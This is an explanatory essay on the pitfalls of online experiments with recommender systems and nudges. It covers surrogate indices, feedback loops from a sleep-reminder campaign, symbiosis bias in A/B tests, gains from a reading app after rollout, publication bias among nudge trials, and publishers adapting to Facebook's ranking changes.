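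Athey and colleagues set aside the long-run results from Riverside. They used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to estimate how employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first six quarters predict employment over all nine years. The resulting index predicted an effect of 6.1 points at Riverside. Assuming the average effect of the first six quarters would continue gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the program's benefits faded. Estimates from this simple average came within two standard errors of the true effect only with more than 25 quarters of data.

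The match is impressive, but the nine-year average includes the six quarters used to predict it, and the Netflix data have a similar overlap. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) uses the same program for a harder task, predicting employment in the ninth year alone. The forecast came closer to the true effect as the early data grew from 16 quarters to 32. Simple extrapolation from 32 quarters still fell outside the confidence interval for the true effect.

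Athey and colleagues also tested their assumptions against the results they had set aside. With six quarters of data, full mediation passed the test, but comparability failed because people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early record. When they dropped the comparability assumption, the effect could have been anywhere from −7.6 to +19.4 points. Without full mediation, the range was −18.6 to +12.4. The index came close to the right answer in Riverside, but the data alone could not have ruled out that the program was harmful.

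The prediction was worse for another training program, the Job Corps, which serves disadvantaged young people in the United States. Participants work and earn less while they are in training, and in ordinary data, low earnings now tend to mean low earnings later. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reports that the standard index substantially underestimated how much the program raised earnings and employment in the fourth year, probably because unmeasured ability affects both early and later earnings. Facebook's cut in notifications similarly had a negative effect at first and a positive one later.

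### When the treatment never stops

Researchers follow the consequences of job training after it ends, but users keep seeing a new ranking every day after the test. What they see in month five can affect month six without having influenced their first two weeks, so full mediation fails however many short-run measures the company records. The standard index estimates the effect of giving users the new ranking for two weeks and then returning them to the old one, but the company wants to know the effect of keeping the new one permanently.

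*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a method for this problem and tries it on two long experiments at the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The researchers use the test to learn how one week's behaviour predicts the next week's, separately for users with the new version and users with the old. They then feed each week's predictions back into the formula to predict the following week, for as many weeks as they need. The forecast for the new version therefore assumes that users keep it throughout. The method still assumes that the week-to-week relationship stays the same.

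The first experiment ran for seven weeks with about 1.3 million users. It added shortcuts to recently used mini-programs (small apps inside WeChat) to the search history. The effect on the number of days per week that people searched rose sharply for two weeks and then levelled off. Using data from the first two weeks, the method overestimated the effect in week seven by only about 5%. Assuming that the effect would stay at its average for those two weeks gave estimates that were consistently too low. WeChat launched the feature.

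The second experiment ran for 20 weeks with 3.6 million users, half of whom saw hot topics in the search box. For seven weeks the effect fluctuated without an obvious trend. After the eighth week it declined steadily, and WeChat did not launch the feature. A 63-day test would have ended in week nine, when the decline was barely visible. The researchers report forecasts made after eight, nine and ten weeks, which correctly projected a further decline.

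Across both experiments, the method cut the average bias by 59.8% compared with simpler forecasts, but its individual predictions were more erratic. In five of the six comparisons in the main results, carrying the early average forward gave a lower mean squared error, which increases with both bias and variability. This supports the workshop participants' view that simple forecasts are hard to beat, even when a better model gets the trend right.

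Airbnb's researchers have worked on the same problem for search rankings. In *Beyond the Experiment Window*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues simulated a ranking change lasting 12 weeks and found that a method built for continuing treatments was less biased than the standard index. The method also became biased when they left out an important influence, such as how keen a user already was to book. The evidence comes only from simulations, whose data the researchers generated to satisfy the method's main assumption.

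### Which tests run long enough to learn from

The two WeChat experiments were WeChat Search's only long tests of a single change during the study period. Other companies also run few long tests, and Sigerson and colleagues report that these companies tend to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Because companies also stop clearly harmful tests early, they have more evidence that their surrogates detect gains than that their surrogates detect losses.

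The most reassuring result from Netflix comes from a study that could include only tests that ran for at least 63 days. If Netflix had stopped the most harmful versions before then, the comparison could not show whether it would have caught them using the two-week predictions.

### When teams start to aim at the surrogate

A surrogate can also stop working because people optimize for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds in its past experiments that changes that raise engagement at seven days also raise it at 60 days. The company adopts seven-day engagement as its target, and a team then discovers that it can raise the number by sending everyone a notification every seven days. In the earlier experiments, people presumably came back after a week because they liked something about the product. There is little reason to expect people who come back because of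 a notification to still be using the product on day 60.

The statistics from the past experiments were correct, but the notifications raise engagement in a way those experiments did not include, so comparability has failed. Testing the surrogate on more old experiments would not reveal the problem, because nobody was trying to exploit the metric when those experiments ran. The same risk applies to the metric Netflix chose using 123 past tests. Its record is relevant only while teams keep improving the product in broadly the same ways. A company that rewards teams for moving a surrogate therefore needs to keep running some new tests to the end.

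Participants also agreed that a surrogate index works well only for experiments of the same class as those it was learned from. An index learned from notification tests may be very misleading for a ranking test, and even notification tests change enough over the years to make an index outdated.

### What the long-run outcomes leave out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns outcomes that matter to the company. Sigerson and colleagues write about long-term business outcomes such as daily users and revenue, and WeChat counted the days on which people searched. A short test can predict these outcomes very well without showing whether users are better off. If a ranking keeps people up at night and they return every evening, the two-week and two-month results will agree, and both will count as a success. The job-training studies are different because they measured things the participants themselves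 wanted, namely a job and higher earnings. To learn whether short-term effects on users' welfare predict later ones, a platform would have to measure sleep, mood or regret at two weeks and again much later, in the same randomized groups.

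## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to bed earlier. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers, as a friend might, that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that in a randomized experiment, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, the treatment group was still using the app more at night than the control group.

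### What the platform did and found

The platform has more than 400 million daily users, and a typical user gets about 400 videos a day. Its recommender scores each video for each user, based on predictions such as how long that person will watch, and puts the videos with the highest scores in the feed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a bonus to the scores of the reminder videos for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended once a user had received one reminder, so the platform boosted at most one video per person during the eight-day campaign.

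Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder. In the control group, 2.3% also received one, because the ordinary ranking could still show people the videos. The table shows the effects by week, using weekly data that give slightly lower figures for the campaign itself.

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
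|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| First week after | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| Fourth week after | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| Eighth week after | +3.6% | no significant effect |

These are averages over everyone in the treatment group, including the four in five who never received a reminder. Among people who received one because of the boost, late-night use rose by an estimated 93% during the campaign. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected. Late-night use fell very slightly among people who had stayed off the app at night in the week before the campaign. This decrease is only marginally significant, but the message may have worked on a few of them.

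An ordinary one-week test would have detected the problem, because late-night use rose from the start. But the platform might then have assumed that the effect would end with the boost. The weekly estimates show more than twice as much extra late-night viewing in the eight weeks after the campaign as during it.

### How one video could change a feed

Luo and colleagues propose that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Someone who rarely gets such videos has few chances to watch them, so the recommender collects little evidence of the interest and continues as before. The boost put a celebrity video in front of these users, and their reactions became new data. The recommender then updated its policy and showed them more related videos after the boost had ended. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change behaviour and the changed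 behaviour becomes data that changes the system. (Retraining a chatbot on its users' ratings can create one too.)

Their mathematical model adds the assumption that updating has a cost, so the recommender ignores small amounts of new evidence. Write m₀ for the recommender's estimate of how much celebrity content a user wants, and θ for the true amount. New data move the estimate to

m = (1 − ω) × m₀ + ω × θ,

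where ω is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with how informative the data are. The recommender changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold Δ, that is, if ω × |θ − m₀| > Δ.

Suppose celebrity videos make up 2% of a user's feed, the user would like 10%, and the threshold is one percentage point. If ordinary viewing gives ω = 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.8 points and nothing changes. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by four points and the new share is 6%. The feed is now closer to what the user likes, so the user watches more. (These numbers are invented.)

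In the model, use rises during the campaign because the boosted content improves the feed. It is hard to believe that one short video among thousands could do this. The first-week increase makes more sense if the recommender reacted within days, or if the reminders affected people more directly.

### Novelty, persuasion or retraining

Games rose from 3.92% of the videos in the recommender's feed to about 4.07% during the campaign, and the increase lasted through the following eight weeks. Anime and sports also gained, while books, cars and news lost. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had already appeared often in the feeds of celebrity fans. These changes are hard to explain by the novelty of the reminders or by the celebrities persuading people that late-night viewing was fun. Novelty should have led people mostly to watch more of the reminders themselves, and the effect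 of persuasion should have faded as people forgot the message.

The reminders could also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people play.

The share of videos that people played rose in almost every category. Luo and colleagues found no significant tendency for it to rise more in categories related to the celebrities, as it should have if the reminder had worked as an advertisement for them. People also didn't watch more live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control. This makes it less likely that the celebrities had just made people fonder of the app.

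The evidence is suggestive, but some of it is weak. The relationship between celebrity content and the share played was positive, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The model also predicts that the recommender will learn most about people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between this group and the group that had been getting the most are not statistically significant.

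The feed may also have changed for a simpler reason. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so people who stay up later may get more of whatever it usually shows at night. The new mix of videos would then be partly a result of the late viewing and not its cause. Luo and colleagues could not observe the recommender's estimates of anyone's tastes, or when it updated them. Researchers could test the role of retraining directly by showing the reminders to two groups and keeping one group's reactions out of the training data. If late-night use stayed high only in the group whose reactions were included, retraining would be the cause.

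So the experiment establishes that the campaign increased late-night use, while the role of retraining is inferred. Nobody measured how long people slept.

### Did the control group change too?

The recommender trains on data from all users, so the treatment group's reactions could have changed the control group's feeds. Videos that treated users watched a lot could also have scored higher for everyone. Luo and colleagues argue that both effects were small because only 10% of users were in the treatment group, the boost changed very little of what those users saw, and each person's recommendations depend mainly on their own history. The platform also updates its models in batches, which delays any effect on other users.

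These are reasons to expect little spillover, but they aren't measurements of it. Luo and colleagues add that any spillover would have moved the control group in the same direction as the treatment group, which would make their estimates a lower bound. That seems likely here. But if the platform had boosted the reminders for everyone, the parts of the recommender shared by all users would have received about ten times as much of the new data, and the experiment can't show what they would have learned from it.

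### When two rankings train on each other's data

Spillovers through training data are a bigger problem when a company tests one recommendation algorithm against another. Each algorithm can learn from the other's users, whose data it wouldn't have if it ran alone, and this biases the comparison. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias. They distinguish it from the feedback loop in which an algorithm learns from its own users, which is part of the algorithm's effect and should be included in the test.

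Suppose a video app's new ranking shows each user a few videos that hardly anyone has watched. Many are bad, which lowers each user's watch time by a minute a day. But the clicks show which ones are good, and recommending those widely adds three minutes. If everyone gets the new ranking, daily watch time rises from 40 minutes to 42.

The company tests the new ranking on half of its users and trains both rankings on all the data. With half as many people trying fresh videos, the app finds half as many good ones, which add 1.5 minutes of viewing. The treatment group watches 40 − 1 + 1.5 = 40.5 minutes. The control group gets the good fresh videos without sitting through the bad ones, so it watches 41.5. The test shows a loss of one minute from the new ranking, which would add two if every user had it. If the old ranking could use only a third of the discoveries, the control group would watch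 40.5 minutes and the two rankings would look equally good.

The field experiment with recently published content, which assigned whole countries to one ranking or the other, provides some evidence that this happens. Brennan and colleagues found that, among control countries, engagement with recent content grew more where users had watched much the same things as users in treated countries. In treated countries, this overlap made almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if data from the treated countries were improving the control ranking's recommendations. But Brennan and colleagues compared each country before and during the experiment, and they acknowledge that this is not rigorous proof. Countries with similar tastes may have changed together for other reasons.

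Shared data can also make the control group worse. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test in which the new ranking uses a piece of information that the old one lacks. For example, the new ranking might use data on who likes football to show football videos only to those people. The old ranking, trained on shared data in which football videos get many clicks, would then start showing them to everyone. This makes the new ranking look better in the test than it is. Training each ranking only on its own data removes the problem but leaves each with less data.

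### When the test still picks the better ranking

Li and colleagues found that the outcome depends on whether the worse algorithm explores too much or too little. Their example is a website that recommends a cleaning company to each customer. An algorithm's regret is how many more customers it would have satisfied by always recommending the best company.

Say company A satisfies 80% of customers and company B 20%. A "greedy" algorithm tries each once and then always recommends the company with the better average so far. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that A disappoints its first customer and B pleases its first, in which case the algorithm never recommends A again. The website then loses an average of 0.6 satisfied customers per recommendation, so the greedy algorithm's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of customers. With a well-designed algorithm that occasionally tries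 both companies, regret grows only with the logarithm of that number.

In a test with shared data, the second algorithm's customers keep rating company A, so the greedy algorithm soon identifies A as better. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the test runs. The second algorithm's regret keeps growing because it still occasionally tries the worse company. The greedy algorithm therefore wins the test, although it performs much worse when run alone.

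An algorithm that explores too much benefits much less from shared data, because the extra exploration worsens its customers' results whether or not the algorithms share data. Li and colleagues prove that, if all customers have the same tastes, the test picks the better algorithm on average for two common families of algorithms that keep exploring. They suggest that symbiosis bias would be smaller for highly personalized recommendations, because one user's data would be less relevant to another's recommendations.

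Their proposed warning sign, a drop in overall results as the apparent winner gets more traffic, may come very late. In their simulation, the greedy algorithm's results stayed artificially good until it had about 96% of the traffic, when overall regret rose sharply. A company that stopped checking at 50% of traffic would have seen nothing wrong before the launch.

### What it costs to keep the data apart

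The most direct remedy is to train each algorithm only on its own group's data. Another is to assign clusters of similar users to the same algorithm, so that most of what it can learn from other people comes from its own group. A country-level test is a simple version of this. The next table shows the effect of both remedies in the fresh-video example, using Brennan and colleagues' model and assuming that 80% of the learning from other people happens within clusters.

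| | Old ranking | New ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ranking running alone | 40.0 | 42.0 | +2.0 |
| Half and half, shared data | 41.5 | 40.5 | −1.0 |
| Half and half, separate data | 40.0 | 40.5 | +0.5 |
| Half and half, clusters | 40.3 | 41.7 | +1.4 |

Training each ranking only on its own users' data gives the right sign here, but it still understates the gain because the new ranking is trained on only half of the users. The error can be worse with a smaller treatment group. If the new ranking runs for 1% of users and finds only 1% as many good videos, its users get the full downside of trying fresh videos and almost none of the benefit, and the test shows a loss of 0.97 minutes. Companies can make the test fairer by training the control ranking on an equally small group, but then they are comparing two poorly trained rankings. They also have to store and train two sets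 of models for every test, which becomes expensive when many tests run at once.

A compromise is to share only some of the data between the models. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Dable, a South Korean company that bids for advertising space. The filter drops an example from the other model's data if the two models would have chosen very different ads or if the other model bid much more. In a simulation, separating the data brought a model's choices about eight times closer to those of a model trained without interference. Also keeping the 22% of the other model's data where both chose the same ad brought them closer still.

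The live test was much less conclusive. It compared several models with a reference model that had trained only on its own traffic. An advertiser paid 19.6 units of local currency per click with the reference model, 9.7 with fully shared data, 10.7 with separate data and 20.0 with a filter based on bids alone. But the test covered one advertiser for three days, and the margins of error overlap, so we can't tell which method is best.

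Clusters let each algorithm train on all the data, but some learning still crosses between groups, and the results are less precise. As a rough rule, Brennan and colleagues expect the error to grow by a factor of √(N/C), where N is the number of users and C the number of clusters. Putting a million users into 10,000 clusters would make the error ten times as large. The rule treats each cluster as a single observation, so it is close to the worst case. Country-level tests have even larger errors because they have very few clusters and the countries differ in size. Their advantage is that many of the effects that pass between friends or through local creators stay within one country.

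In Brennan and colleagues' main simulations, clustering usually reduced the bias less than separating the data did, but the comparison depended on how easily users could be grouped by taste. The simulations had only 100 users, so they don't show which method would work best on a large platform.

A company can also divide its videos, as well as its users, between the groups, so that neither algorithm can recommend what the other has discovered. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports a live experiment of this kind, in which one group had slots reserved for fresh and little-watched content. More of that content found an audience within seven days, and the advantage persisted over three months. This design can show whether exploration helps new content succeed, but it is less suited to measuring how much users benefit, because each group can choose from only part of the catalogue.

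Pinterest rejected the design for measuring effects on users because a test on a small percentage of users would show them only that same percentage of the content. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes the company's alternative, a long-term holdout in which one group gets no fresh content and the comparison group has the same amount of content removed at random. Both groups therefore choose from equally large collections. Pinterest found that showing fresh content had a negative effect in the short run, but that later gains in retention outweighed it.

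## A reading app and government nudges, before and after rollout

In the fresh-video example, the new ranking gained more from a full launch than its test suggested. Social programs more often do worse at full scale than in their tests. Researchers call this loss a voltage drop (Collins, *John List’s The Voltage Effect*, a review of the economist's book on scaling). The opposite seems to have happened with Freadom, an English-reading app for Indian children. Personalized recommendations raised engagement in a two-week trial, and *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the effect was 2.5 times as large for students who received them during five months of deployment.

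### The two-week trial

Freadom offers short illustrated stories in several sections of its home page, and editors used to choose the stories for each school grade. In one section, the researchers replaced the editors' choices with collaborative filtering, which predicts how much a child will like a story from the records of children with similar tastes. The method needs a long record for each child, so the trial included only students with at least 60 past interactions with stories, about 15% of all users.

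The researchers randomly assigned 7,750 of these students to the personalized section or the editors' version. About 3,000 opened the app during the two weeks, and the results cover only them. Students earned 1 point for finishing a story, 0.5 for starting one and 0.3 for just opening its page. In the personalized section the average rose from 0.28 points to 0.45, a gain of 60%. Across the whole app it rose from 3.79 to 4.32, a gain of 14%, which suggests students were not simply moving their reading from one section to another. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 27% to 93% for the section and about zero to 28% for the app.

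### Comparing students on either side of a threshold

After the trial, the company gave personalization to every eligible student, so it no longer had a randomized control group. Agrawal and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design instead, which compares people just above an eligibility threshold with people just below it.

Suppose the threshold is 60 past interactions, as it was for the trial. Students with 40 interactions read 1.0 story a month in the section, students with 50 read 1.1, students with 59 read 1.2 and students with 61 read 2.2. (These numbers are invented.) Reading rises gradually with past use and then jumps by one story at the threshold. Two extra interactions can't plausibly explain the jump, so researchers using this design attribute it to personalization.

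This works only if nothing else changes at the threshold and people can't choose which side they fall on. *How does course recommendation impact student outcomes?* (2025) applies the design to a test score that steers college students toward remedial writing courses. It checks whether scores bunch around the cutoff, which would suggest manipulation, and finds no sign of it. Children are unlikely to have read extra stories to qualify for better recommendations, so manipulation is not much of a concern at Freadom.

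A threshold can also affect people who never cross it. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) studies a merit scholarship that helped the students who received it, while the threshold seems to have discouraged others. A comparison at the cutoff would capture the scholarship's benefit but miss the discouragement. This problem, too, matters less for a rule the children probably knew nothing about.

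The more serious limitation is that the design estimates the effect only for students near the threshold, not for the heaviest readers or the large majority of users, whose records were too short to qualify. The trial's 60% and 14% are averages over all eligible students who opened the app, so the factor of 2.5 compares two different groups of students.

### Why the effect may have grown

The difference between the groups could raise or lower the ratio. In the trial, the heavier-using half of the students gained about 0.30 points in the personalized section and the lighter half about 0.09. Students near the threshold are presumably among the lighter users, so their gain in points should have been smaller than the trial average. But the percentage gain was larger for students who had not used the section in the two weeks before the trial (87%, from a very low base) than for those who had (54%).

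Timing may also have mattered. A student who has just reached the threshold has been reading recently, while many students in the trial had built up their record earlier and then lost interest. More than half of them never opened the app during the two weeks. The trial's results exclude those students, but some of the others may have been losing interest too.

The recommender could also have improved through the kind of retraining described in the previous section. It produced new predictions every week, and full deployment gave it many more reactions to personalized stories than the trial had. Agrawal and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but they can't separate the effect of an improved recommender from that of the differences between the students. To separate the two, the company could have kept a random group of students on the trial's version and compared them with students who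 got the updated one.

Chance is another possible explanation, since the trial's estimate is so imprecise. If the true gain in the trial was 90% instead of the estimated 60%, an effect 2.5 times the estimate would be only about 1.7 times the true gain.

### Why the gains came early

Personalization helped most in a student's first weeks. This early peak can't explain why the deployment estimate was higher than the trial's, because the trial also measured students' first two weeks with personalization. If anything, the deployment estimate should have been lower, because it averaged over a longer period.

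The gains may have faded because students who read a lot worked down from their best matches to mediocre ones. Each week the recommender ranked the stories by their predicted appeal to the student and put the top 15 in the section. When the student started a story, the recommender replaced it with the next one on the list.

Imagine a child who looks at ten stories a week in a catalogue of 100 and would enjoy 20 of them. The editors' order spreads those 20 evenly, while the recommender puts most of them first:

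| Stories the child enjoys | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Weeks 5–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' order | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Personalized order | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 20 |

A two-week test would find 11 enjoyable stories against 4, but after ten weeks the totals are equal. This example is deliberately extreme. Real children may give up long before week ten, and then it helps to put the best stories first. A child who has enjoyed the first few may also read more in total.

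Agrawal and colleagues found that as students used up the best stories, the recommender's predictions of how well the remaining ones would match fell sharply. They conclude that the supply of stories, more than the quality of the algorithm, came to limit the gains. The gains may also have faded because the comparison group gradually received personalization too, if students just below the threshold qualified a few weeks later. That would narrow the gap between the groups, but it wouldn't make the predicted matches worse, so the decline in match quality favours the supply explanation.

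The comparison at the threshold mostly leaves out heavy readers, who would run out of good stories soonest. Their gains may have faded faster than the five-month results suggest.

### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge tries to change behaviour without forbidding anything or changing financial incentives much, for example by simplifying a letter or sending a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with all comparable trials run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States. One works with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities. In a typical trial, a city sent postcards encouraging people to bring their homes up to code.

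| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Different nudges | 74 | 243 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from the nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |

The two columns cover different sets of nudges, rather than the same nudges in a small trial and then a large one. Academic researchers more often used face-to-face contact, while the nudge units relied more on letters and emails, reported stricter institutional constraints, and tracked outcomes over longer periods. The comparison therefore shows the gap between the published record and what governments achieve, but gives only indirect evidence of what happens to a given nudge when a government adopts it.

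DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. In their 2020 working paper, they had concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap, so the exact share depends on the statistical model. Selective publication and differences between the nudges are also hard to separate, because researchers tend to run face-to-face nudges on small samples.

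The evidence that selection played a large part is still strong. Among the academic papers, more than four times as many had a best result just above the usual bar for statistical significance as just below it. The nudge units kept a record of every trial, and their results show no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimated in 2020 that researchers wrote up and published only about a tenth of trials without a significant result. The academic nudges with large samples had effects of around one point, similar to those of the nudge units.

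The academic average has problems besides selection. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) traced its three largest effects to a study of organic bananas in a Swedish supermarket. That study compared purchases by shoppers who heard a message with the previous week's sales, instead of using a randomized control group. Uri, Joe and Leif found two more invalid results among the seven largest. DellaVigna and Linos then dropped the problematic studies and got an average of 6.4 points, still far above 1.4.

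Uri and colleagues also question what it means to average things as different as banana purchases and stickers refusing junk mail. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes a related point about a reanalysis by Maier and colleagues, which put the average nudge effect at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. In the same kind of model, the estimated standard deviation of true effects around the average is about 0.3. If the true effects are normally distributed, about 30% of nudges have an effect above 0.2 standard deviations. An average near zero can therefore include many nudges worth using, and a government needs to know whether the one it is about to adopt is among them.

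### How selection alone can produce a voltage drop

We can use the sample sizes in the two collections to calculate what selection would do if scale had no effect. Suppose every nudge raises take-up by exactly 1.4 points, in every trial and after every rollout. The median academic trial could reliably detect effects of 6.3 points or more, which implies a standard error of about 2.25 points. An estimate from that trial would then have to exceed 1.96 × 2.25 = 4.4 points to be statistically significant.

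Only about 9% of such trials would reach that bar, by luck, and their estimates would average about 5.5 points. If journals published only these trials, readers would expect 5.5 points from a rollout and see 1.4, even though the nudge had not changed. The median nudge-unit trial had a standard error of about 0.3 points. Nearly all trials with that precision would give significant results, and their average would be very close to 1.4.

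This is the winner's curse, the bias described earlier that comes from picking the highest estimate. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) points out that it also arises when a company launches every change that passes a significance test. Say a company tests 1,000 changes whose true effects on watch time average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. Each test has a standard error of 0.5%, and the company launches every change with an estimate above 0.98%. It will launch about 83 changes, with an average estimated gain of 1.3% and an average true gain of 0.65%.

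If the company adds up the estimates to report what its experiments achieved, it will report twice the real total. *MUSE* (2025) credits Lee and Shen (2018) with studying this problem and proposing corrections. A simple correction shrinks each estimate toward the average of all the changes tested. When that average is zero and true effects and errors are normally distributed, the best guess is

true effect ≈ estimate × V / (V + s²),

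where V is the variance of true effects across changes and s is the standard error of the test. In the example V and s² are equal, so the company should halve every estimate. The calculation requires a record of all the tests, including the failures, because the company can't work out V from the winners alone.

The 83 changes still add value on average, and the company may have been right to launch them even though the winner's curse inflated its estimates. Berman and colleagues separate the error in a winner's estimate from regret, the loss from picking a worse option than the best one available. Regret depends only on which option is chosen. The company makes a mistake if it compares the inflated estimates with the cost of running the new version, or if it treats the smaller gain after launch as evidence that users have changed.

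People make the same mistake with nudges. DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the average effect in the nudge-unit trials, and the median answer was 4 points. People who worked on nudges in practice gave a median of 1.95, much closer to the actual average of 1.4.

### When an algorithm's effect could grow

The winner's curse was less of a risk at Freadom because the researchers chose the recommender by how accurately it predicted students' past reactions to stories, then ran one trial of it. A company that instead tests 20 recommenders on students and reports the best result should expect the winner to do worse after launch than in the test, however well the algorithm learns.

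Software also avoids some of the losses that fixed programs suffer. An expanding tutoring scheme may have to hire less experienced tutors, while every student on an app gets the same software. A recommender can also learn from each new reader, unlike a reminder letter that a city sends to more people. *Scaling Nudges The Roles of Baseline Motivation and Substitution Effects* (2025) adds two reasons why nudges have smaller effects at scale: the people reached may be less motivated, and a nudge may increase one activity at the expense of another. An app can have both problems, although Freadom's trial found no sign of the second within the app.

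*The Editor and the Algorithm*, a study of online news, found that human editors got more engagement than personalized recommendations when the algorithm had little data about a reader or when news was breaking. The benefit of additional data diminished quickly, so an app with a small user base may gain a lot from its first months of deployment and little from later growth.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that trial estimates for algorithms may be lower bounds on their effects at scale. An effect that grew in one app doesn't show that effects usually grow. Roblox's launches also did better than its tests, but the effect of WeChat's hot topics declined within 20 weeks. Even at Freadom, projecting the first weeks' gain over a year would probably have given too high an estimate. Researchers are also more likely to write up an effect that grows after rollout than the usual disappointment, because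 growth is surprising.

Engagement may not be a good guide to how much English the children learned, either. A trial in 80 public schools in Rajasthan, India, measured learning directly. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized evaluations, students whose school schedule included personalized learning software scored 0.22 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.20 higher in Hindi after 18 months. So personalized software can raise test scores in ordinary public schools, but the trial didn't test whether its effect grows as more schools adopt it.

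To support a general claim about algorithms, researchers would need a record like the one the nudge units kept, covering every launch at several companies, whatever the result. For each launch, the record would need to include the trial estimate and a later estimate, measured the same way for the same kind of users.

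## Publishers, friends and sellers affected only when everyone is treated

When Freadom personalized one child's stories, the next child could still read the same catalogue. On a social network, a new ranking can change what publishers write once it reaches enough readers. Everyone then sees the new posts, including people who still have the old ranking. A simple formula shows what this does to an A/B test:

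outcome = dT + es

T is 1 for a user who has the new version and 0 for a user who doesn't, and s is the share of all users who have it. The direct effect, d, applies only to users with the new version. The spillover, e, is the change in everyone's outcome as s rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose a new ranking favours posts that start arguments. People who have it enjoy their feeds more, by 2 points on a satisfaction scale, so d = +2. Publishers respond with cruder posts, which would cost every user 3 points if everyone had the new ranking, so e = −3. (These numbers are invented.)

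| Share with the new ranking | Users with it | Users without it | Difference | Average of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.97 | −0.03 | +2 | −0.01 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −1.5 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 90% | −0.7 | −2.7 | +2 | −0.9 |
| 100% | −1 | none left | none | −1 |

The spillover reaches both groups, so it disappears when the company subtracts one average from the other: (d + es) − es = d. The measured gain is 2 points whatever share of users gets the new ranking, and running the test longer or on more people doesn't reveal the spillover. The global treatment effect, which is the difference between s = 1 and s = 0, is d + e = −1. Letting users choose wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each of them is better off with the new ranking whatever the others have.

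The last column shows the damage, but at a share of 1% the damage is a hundredth of a point. As the share grows, holidays, news and other launches also move the average.

The publishers' response is a form of interference. It is also an equilibrium effect, which means it appears only after users, producers, competitors and prices have all adjusted to a change made for everyone.

### How newspapers and parties wrote for Facebook

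In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) studied how newspapers responded when Facebook reduced political content in all users' feeds, a change it announced on July 19, 2022. Shen compared the online and print headlines of the same articles in 11 US newspapers, and scored each headline's slant by whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. The print headlines serve as a control because Facebook's ranking doesn't affect who sees them.

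In the three weeks before the announcement, the gap between the print and Facebook versions of a headline was 0.71 larger for each extra unit of slant in the print version. In the three weeks after, that figure fell to 0.41. The average post got 27% fewer views, but people who saw a post commented on it or shared it about as often as before. The newspapers posted as much as before, in the same emotional tone. This suggests that editors were responding to Facebook and not to a change in readers' tastes.

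The slant score is crude. In one of Shen's examples, a *New York Times* headline about repealing "the Affordable Care Act" scores as strongly left-leaning, while the print version, about dismantling "the Care Act", scores as neutral, though few readers would notice a political difference. The estimate also covers only a few weeks and a small number of newspapers, and it was smaller when measured over a four-week window. In Shen's model, Facebook's algorithm accounts for about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online, but this figure depends on the model's assumptions about how readers, newspapers and the platform behave.

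The accounts of Facebook's larger ranking change of January 2018 are more vivid, but the evidence about cause is weaker. The company wanted more "meaningful social interactions" between users. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a point system in which a like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction for 5 and a significant comment for 30. Arguments produce a lot of comments, so posts that started them could score highly. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

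According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018, months after the new ranking went live, showed that the change had mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. If Facebook compared users who had the new ranking with users who didn't, both groups were seeing whatever publishers and political parties had begun to write for it, so the comparison would not have shown the effect of that content.

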